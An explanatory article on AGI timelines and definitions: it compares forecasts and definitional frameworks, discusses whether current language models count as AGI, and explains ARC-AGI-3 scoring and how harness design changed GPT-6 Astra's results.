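# Artificial General Intelligence Timelines and the Claim That AI Can Still Perform Only Some Human Functions

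## What the claim says and what a timeline forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive tasks at human level. Definitions differ on which tasks count, how well a system must do them and at what cost. A timeline forecasts when AI will reach a stated milestone, which may be AGI or something narrower. The useful ones give a probability for each year instead of a single date. Published timelines for AI that could do most human cognitive work now range from 2027 to mid-century.

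People who doubt the early dates usually point to what AI cannot yet do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI can automate only simple office and cognitive tasks, and that work requiring judgment and social skill will take longer, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* (October 2026). In December, Evgeny Ogorodnikov, author of the Russian channel Grafonomika, expressed a similar view in Вести.ru's *Эксперт рассказал, в чем ИИ проигрывает человеку*, saying that AI cannot compete with people in processes of ten or twenty steps because its errors accumulate.

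A short version of these statements would be something like "AGI can still perform only some human functions." Hassabis, Acemoglu and Ogorodnikov were all talking about current AI, but the short version replaces "AI" with "AGI", which makes it hard to judge.

### Narrow and general AI

Researchers call a system narrow when it handles only one kind of task, however well. Gideon Lichfield, in an April 2025 column in the Taipei Times, cites Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. Both far exceeded human ability at their one task. A general system can handle different kinds of task, including some its builders never prepared it for.

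The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates back to at least 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same words to the researcher Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays, and the term became widely used. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term appealed to people in the field who felt that colleagues had drifted into training computers for single games and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was wasting effort.

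Breadth and skill are separate measurements. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (LLMs, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes this comparison and concludes that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* sets this view beside those of AGI pioneers who disagree. Lichfield counts the same models as narrow, because one that passes a bar exam may still botch turning a client's conversation into a legal brief. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree that a model failed at the brief and still disagree about whether it is general.

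### Three readings of the wording

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all". Under that definition, an AGI that performs only some cognitive functions is a contradiction. OpenAI's charter sets a lower standard, describing systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes that phrase while arguing that the term AGI has no precise meaning. A system that meets OpenAI's definition might still fail at some work, but "only some" suggests a modest share, which would fall short of "most". So the speaker probably means something else.

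The speaker usually means today's general-purpose models, the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and is using "AGI" as a grander word for AI. If "AGI" is replaced with "current AI", the sentence becomes an ordinary factual claim whose truth depends on when it is made, because it can be true of the models on sale in one month and false of their successors.

Some speakers do believe AGI is here, and they set the threshold low enough for that to be true. In March 2026 an interviewer asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about AGI defined as AI that could build a company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered that this had already happened, but he put the chance of such AI agents building another Nvidia at practically zero, as Ferra.ru's *Дженсен Хуанг заявил, что ИИ уже достиг человеческого уровня. Но есть нюанс* reports. The two answers are consistent, because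 an AI could meet that definition and still do only some of what people do. Business Today's *What is AGI and are we anywhere close to it?* opens with Huang's remark but says AGI does not exist, because it takes the full range of human intelligence as the standard. In 2023 DeepMind researchers proposed a graded scale on which ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI", at or somewhat above the level of an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. The claim that "emerging AGI" has limits is true almost by definition, and it leaves open how far off the higher grades are.

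The missing functions may also be physical. Early tests of machine intelligence included physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that could grease a car, and a test often attributed to Steve Wozniak of Apple asks a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with objects. The definitions then covered only cognitive work, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A system could be an AGI under such a definition and still be unable to fold a shirt. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts that LLMs lead to human-level AI, points to the absence of domestic robots. He is right that they are absent, and that may reassure people who do physical work, such as plumbers, but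 a system that never learns to fold shirts could still do all of an accountant's work.

### Description, forecast and reassurance

Even with the wording corrected, people conflate three claims: the description that AI systems now lack some human functions, the forecast that they will continue to lack them for a long time, and the reassurance that there is therefore no urgent cause for concern.

The description, the forecast and the reassurance all appear within a few lines of the Oman Observer's *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times column. The columnist writes that LLMs cannot do the vast majority of human jobs "without skidding into disaster here and there" (description) and that no upgrade or new model will change that (forecast). The columnist is therefore not listening to predictions of imminent mass job losses (reassurance). The reassurance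 covers only jobs, since the columnist still expects AI to destabilise society. Sammons (2026), in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, moves from description to forecast in one sentence, arguing that AI covers only "a thin slice" of intelligence and that AGI therefore "isn't happening any time soon, if ever".

Evidence for the description comes from observing present systems at work. Much of it comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare models. But Mitchell warns that a machine that does well on an exam may not be able to do what a person with the same result could do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. Observing present systems can establish that a function is missing today, but it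 can't by itself establish how long that function will be missing.

A forecast needs evidence about how fast the measured abilities have grown, what causes the gap, and how accurate similar forecasts have been. Ogorodnikov's point about accumulating errors illustrates this, because it depends on an error rate that can change. Suppose a model gets each step of a process wrong 5% of the time, the errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance of finishing $n$ steps without a mistake is $0.95^n$, which is 60% for ten steps and 36% for twenty. His own figure, even odds of failure, is about right for 13 or 14 steps. At a 1% error rate, the model finishes twenty steps without a mistake 82% of the time, and the odds of failure become even only at 69 steps. His description is fair at 5%, but a forecast depends on how long the error rate stays there and whether the system learns to catch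 its own mistakes.

Hassabis's statements show that the two claims are only loosely connected, because his estimate for AGI shortened by years while the gaps he named in AI's abilities stayed much the same. In January 2026 he said AI still lacked continual learning, good long-term memory, learning from a few examples, and better reasoning and planning. In April his list again included continual learning, memory and reasoning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away in October 2026.

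The description would carry more weight as a forecast if a gap followed from the way the systems work. LeCun argues that one does, because LLMs cannot build a "world model", an internal picture good enough to predict the consequences of actions, so training on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, that rules out one method, but developers can change methods, and LeCun has founded a company to build the alternative. The New York Times column argues similarly that LLMs produce what is plausible and cannot check what is true. But it considerably weakens the case for "no upgrades" by conceding that software around the model could check the results and, in theory, make most jobs more like coding, where the columnist agrees AI is already having an impact.

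Past forecasts are evidence too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with an accurate record on short-range questions, had underestimated it by more. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and not by much.

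To support the reassurance, evidence must show which functions a given danger requires, whether AI already has them, and how long preparation would take. Someone can fully accept that AI performs only some human functions and still not be reassured, as Legg did in September 2026. He rejected claims that AGI had arrived, gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and warned that capability must not run ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, goes further. In Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, he expects systems that are stupid in some ways and dangerous in others, with no "AGI moment" to signal the danger.

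### How to read a timeline

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be scored unless it defines the milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi asks "Time until what?" and lists answers ranging from a particular capability to an irreversible loss of human control. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, criticizes the investor Nathan Benaich for ending the list of predictions in his 2026 State of AI report with "AGI 2027" and not defining it. The report scores its earlier predictions each year, and it counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but it is hard to see how it will score this one without a definition.

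A forecaster can state the probability that AI will have reached a given milestone by the end of each year. The figures below are invented.

| By the end of | Chance that AI has reached the milestone |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% |
| 2029 | 20% |
| 2032 | 36% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2045 | 70% |
| 2060 | 82% |
| 2100 | 90% |

The median is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2035. A headline would probably read "AGI by 2035", which omits most of the table. The same forecaster gives a 20% chance by 2029 and a 30% chance that the milestone is still unmet at the end of 2045. The chance that it falls in 2035 is only about 5%. Another forecaster could have the same median but give a 2% chance by 2029, and a ministry planning for the next three years ought to treat the two forecasts very differently. The last row shows a 10% chance that the milestone comes after 2100 or never. Forecasters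 prefer medians to averages partly because "never" has no numerical value to include in an average.

Many timelines are also conditional. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the forecast conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an unconditional figure, a reader has to supply the chance of a slowdown. If the forecast were 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown were 30%, the overall probability would be $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$. Accounting for a slowdown would therefore bring a "likely" forecast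 below even odds without any change in views about the technology.

Current forecasts differ widely. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Inc. Россия reports that Legg has raised his figure for AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, speaks of perhaps one to four years in Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*. At the other end, Lee cites a median of 2050 from LEAP, a standing panel of experts, and Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) mentions sceptics who talk of decades or even centuries. The newest early dates rely heavily on a study of Anthropic by the research group METR, from which the company redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*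 (2026) points out. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are predicting different things. Legg's "minimal AGI" has to do what people can typically do, while LEAP's AGI has to beat a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

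## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

Any definition of AGI involves several choices. One is the comparison group, which is typical people for Legg and top-tenth experts for LEAP.

### What a definition has to settle

Some definitions are based on paid work, and others on mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. Definitions also differ in breadth. The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher covers a single occupation, while its Top-Expert-Dominating AI covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

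The choice of human baseline matters most for skills that few people have. Most adults can't read chest X-rays, so a system that reads them badly still does better than the typical adult, but outperforming a radiologist is much harder.

A definition should state whether AGI has to succeed once, usually or nearly always, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. This requirement is easy to leave out. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects published definitions, including one from 2022 in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires reliability comparable to a human's or better. Definitions often omit cost too. LEAP sets a cost limit, but OpenAI's and DeepMind's definitions don't.

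Whether a definition includes physical work can by itself decide how general a system is judged to be. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensing and movement and half to the average of several cognitive domains. A language model with no body and full marks in every cognitive domain would score 0.5 out of 1. It would get full marks under most of the definitions below, because they leave out physical work.

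The remaining choice is whether to define general intelligence by what a system can do or by how well it learns. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued for learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account the knowledge its builders gave it, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. He reasoned that developers can reach high skill at any fixed task with enough training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of how a system would handle an unfamiliar task. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, Chollet's measure rates the first much higher. He built the ARC puzzles, the origin of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, to test this efficiency.

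### Paid work and levels of skill

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition suits a reader who wants to know about jobs, but "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If AI outperformed people at tasks that fill 60% of working hours but earn 40% of wages, it would be AGI by hours but not by wages. The definition also includes physical work such as roofing and nursing, so a purely digital system would have to outperform people at enough other work to qualify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably disagree about even the year it arrived, according to Scientific American.

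In 2023, DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris introduced "emerging AGI" and graded systems on two axes, generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general, and "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the upper levels of performance.

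| Level | Performance the system has to reach |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow Virtuoso. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the large language models of about 2024 are Emerging AGI, and no deployed system had reached Competent AGI when Morris and her colleagues wrote. The step from Emerging to Competent is larger than it looks, because Emerging systems are compared with unskilled people and Competent systems with skilled ones.

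A general system earns a level by reaching the threshold on most tasks, so its level depends on which tasks are listed and what "most" means. Suppose a model matches the median skilled adult on 70 tasks out of 100. It is Competent if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 80%. If an evaluator adds 50 tasks about learning on the job and the model fails them all, its share drops to 47% and it is not Competent under either definition. Morris and her colleagues did not specify the tasks, or how many a system must pass to count as general rather than narrow. Morris told Scientific American that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research".

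The researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing all systems into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. A coding agent would fall between the extremes, since it is much broader than a chess program but may be useless outside software.

### From a typical person to Einstein

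Legg's minimal AGI only has to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. It doesn't have to match experts, but it can't have gaps that would be surprising in an ordinary adult. A system that proves theorems but can't remember what its user told it yesterday doesn't qualify. Under this definition, Legg can expect AGI soon and still deny that it has arrived.

Hassabis's definition includes the rarest human achievements. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he proposed an "Einstein test" (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026). Developers would train an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If yes, it's AGI," he said (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version that stops at 1901 and requires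 the AI to derive Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. A system with knowledge up to 1911 could read those papers. The test came up again in October, alongside his shortened forecast (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

A pass would be strong evidence of originality, but it wouldn't show that a system meets Hassabis's own definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities. A system could derive relativity and still have no memory that lasts from one week to the next. Nearly every physicist would also fail the test. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, points out that nobody requires a Nobel-winning discovery before calling a physicist with a PhD intelligent. The test would also be hard to run, because developers would have to remove every later hint of the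 answer from the training data and make do with what people had written by 1911.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and analysing which results rise and fall together. The paper excludes six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, and defines ten machine domains from the rest.

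Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. Each domain has smaller tests. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. In one question, the model must describe the main conflict in a film that the user showed it the previous weekend.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
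|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Because the domains count equally, strength in one makes up for weakness in another. A model with full marks in nine domains and GPT-5's zero in memory storage would score 90%, apparently close to AGI, even though it could not retain anything it learned after a session ended. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise objects that the arithmetic mean treats abilities as if they could substitute for one another.

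Scoring by the weakest domain gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 0%, even though GPT-4 had zeros in four domains and GPT-5 in only one. It would also rank a model with 6% in every domain above a model with 100% in nine and 5% in the tenth. Under either rule, a model needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%, so the choice between them doesn't affect what counts as AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads 57% as the share of the distance already covered.

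The 43 points GPT-5 lacked are more informative than its total. Of these, 23 were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-4 had the same scores. The 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came entirely from the other seven domains.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses AGI definitions against common criteria, credits the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing its domains in advance, so nobody can drop a domain after seeing that a model does poorly in it. It finds the definition unclear on whether performance in response to prompts is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation.

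In March 2026 DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, with Legg and Morris among the co-authors), a framework with no total score. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes measuring speed separately, because speed depends partly on hardware. Social cognition gets much more room than in the Hendrycks score, where understanding other people's mental states is worth 2 points out of 100.

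Evaluators would test a system on private, independently checked tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is close to a weakest-domain rule, but the profile still shows improvement in other faculties.

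One of their example profiles is a system that beats the sample median in all ten faculties. Most people would fail this standard, although it sounds like a description of an ordinary person. Half the sample falls below the median in each faculty, so if the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. Human abilities do correlate, but if scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would still be only one in eleven.

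The framework has not yet produced any conclusions about a real model. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They would also test a model together with its harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and attempts, and they acknowledge that the model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness. A harness that saves notes between sessions could raise the memory score of a model that retains nothing itself. Reynolds regards such external storage as faking persistence, but an employer might not care whether the model or the harness stores the information.

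### Whether AGI is already here

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that current language models are AGI. The philosophy site Daily Nous reports in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that they start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then remove requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field. They sort the remaining evidence into tiers, according to Johnson in the University of California's account of the article.

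The lowest tier requires conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text. In March 2025, researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The next tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors say that frontier models have reached the first two tiers. They also say that few humans reach the third, so demanding it of AI, as Hassabis's test does, would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. The writer Robin Sloan sets an even lower bar. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he argues that every earlier AI had a particular purpose and that generality alone is enough for AGI.

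In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and his co-authors have changed the meaning of the term. They cite Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and say that passing known tests doesn't demonstrate this ability. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar data, and such models may do worse when conditions change slightly. Mitchell has similar doubts about exams, because tests written for people can't show whether a model is repeating its training data or learning flexibly. Olympiad medals partly address this concern because the problems are new each year, though they are still of a familiar kind.

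The two sides also disagree about errors. Chen and his co-authors compare AI hallucinations, the false statements that models make confidently, to human false memories and biases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues report an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final classifications often matched, but when evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. This is a good reason not to treat the two kinds of error as equivalent, because it is much easier to work with someone who hesitates when the evidence is weak.

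Their economic evidence is weaker. The studies they cite on how many job tasks AI can perform date from 2023, well before the models in dispute, and Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years is a forecast about the economy. They also criticize others for defining AGI in economic terms, so it is odd that they treat modest economic effects as evidence against AGI. Chen and his co-authors reject economic definitions too.

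Marcus made a similar case with Ernest Davis three years earlier, in answer to Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had also declared that AGI was here. The failures Marcus and Davis listed included counting and five-digit multiplication (Marcus, 2023, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*). Marcus's demand for reliability has held up better than these examples. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, gave GPT-5 full marks in all five branches of mathematics but 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations.

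Chollet's question about learning also applies here. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, where the rules stay the same, but it's less convincing for a job in which the work keeps changing and a slow learner is always behind.

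Several philosophers who responded at Daily Nous objected to other steps in the argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines AGI by what humans can do, then dismisses the requirement of a body as anthropocentric bias, although some human cognitive tasks involve movement. Will Conner thought a general intelligence might need to form new goals in response to new situations. Chen and his co-authors concede that current models don't do this, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it answered only when asked.

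Tim Maudlin argued that good output doesn't prove intelligence. A large enough look-up table could in principle pair every typed input with a suitable reply, and nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table might have to be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin's point is conceptual. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, also traces the claim to functionalism, which identifies minds by what they do. In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known way these models generate text explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. Bergen, however, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

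These objections concern whether "intelligence" is the right word, and they have little effect on most forecasts. A system that did everything an accountant does would compete with accountants even if it were a gigantic look-up table. The disagreements over reliability, learning and goals do affect forecasts, because a system that lacks these can't do some of the work.

### Whether general intelligence exists at all

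Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children's rapidly changing minds make them flexible, fast learners but poor long-term planners. Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Mitchell (2024) is more cautious, writing in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers dispute whether the term means anything coherent.

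Psychologists have a technical notion of general intelligence, the "g factor". People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common underlying ability. People debating AI have mostly ignored that literature, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes. Borrowing from it would be risky anyway, because a test that tracks wider abilities in humans may not track them in a machine, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A person who does well on an IQ test can probably also follow a conversation and plan a trip, but a high score from a language model doesn't justify the same inference.

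Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments. They argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices, because there is no neutral way to list and weight all the possible goals. For example, GPT-5 averages 97% over knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 27% over the three memory domains, so its overall score depends on how the domains are weighted. Choosing equal weights gives 57%.

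But the argument doesn't rule out every comparison. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. And a system that matched well-educated adults in every domain would pass under any weighting. The choice of weights does affect the score of a partly capable system, and a critic could still dispute the list of domains. Chen and his co-authors assume that humans have general intelligence and set the opposing view aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Their assumption is a reasonable starting point for a definition, but it doesn't answer Gopnik's objection.

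The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. On this view, AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another. A reader who accepts this can still use a timeline that names particular abilities.

### One model under five definitions

The table's verdicts are for GPT-5 because Hendrycks and colleagues published a full set of scores for it. Developers have since released stronger models, so the last column lists what a newer model would have to show. The Levels of AGI verdict is inferred from the rating of earlier models. The verdict under OpenAI's charter is a judgment, since nobody has settled how to measure "most" work.

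| Definition | Is GPT-5 AGI? | Main reason | What a newer model would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Yes | Frontier models converse like people and solve expert problems in several fields | Nothing more |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Emerging AGI; Competent unproven | Models of about 2024 already had this rating, but the tasks for the next level are unspecified | Median skilled-adult performance on most non-physical tasks |
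| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 57% | It stores no new long-term memories and has gaps in seven other domains | Full marks in all ten domains |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | It depends on people to set its tasks and check its work | Better results than people at most paid work, with high autonomy |
| Hassabis's "all the cognitive capabilities" | No | It lacks lasting memory and has not passed the Einstein test | Every human cognitive ability, including original scientific theory |

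## Finding out what current systems can and cannot do

The verdicts on GPT-5 are based on failures from 2025, and newer models may succeed where it failed. Testing this requires specifying the exact task, the model and date, any software added to the model, the number of attempts, the success rate that counts as a pass, and how well people do on the same task. The claim "AI can't learn an unfamiliar game" leaves out all of these details. A testable version is that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, with no added software, couldn't learn new puzzle games that ordinary people had solved at first sight. Researchers can rerun the same test on the next model.

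### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in Chollet's series, tests almost exactly that claim. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning by experimenting. The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different rules.

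A model's score for a level is $(h/a)^2$, where $h is the human baseline number of actions and $a$ is the number the model takes, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal reasoning does not lower the score, however long it lasts. The foundation stops a model when it reaches five times the human number of actions, at which point it could score only 4% for the level.

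Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. If a model matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 3, it has completed two of the five levels but scores $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25)/15$, or 10%.

The best score at launch in March 2026 was about half a percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. In the foundation's April revision, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. The human baseline had also become slightly easier, changing from the second-best of ten players to the upper-median player among those who completed the level.

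A model could score 0.5% in quite different ways. If every game had five levels, it could match people on the first level of four of the 55 games and complete nothing else, or it could complete the first level of all 55 using 3.7 times as many actions as people. Either way, it would have barely got past the introductory levels, so "AI can't do this" was a fair description of these models in March.

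The human scores need the same careful reading. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game was eligible if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. So some people could solve each game, while an ordinary player might still fail many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low human score, but one would expect a score well below 100% given how the games were chosen.

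### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* the same day. On the 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter. The table shows some of the settings that ARC Prize tried, with the cost of each run.

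| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. Models like Astra reason privately before they reply. The Standard harness preserves only the notes that Astra writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning, and it compresses the older part of the history when the history gets long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

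Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. In July, OpenAI's staff looked through its attempts to see why and found that the official harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

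Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which lets it remember its own thinking. Working under the Standard harness is like playing chess while forgetting everything after each move except what is in a written note, so the results depend on the quality of the notes as well as on skill. Both figures can be right because they measure performance under different conditions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, which makes it the better basis for comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer gets because it uses features that any developer can switch on.

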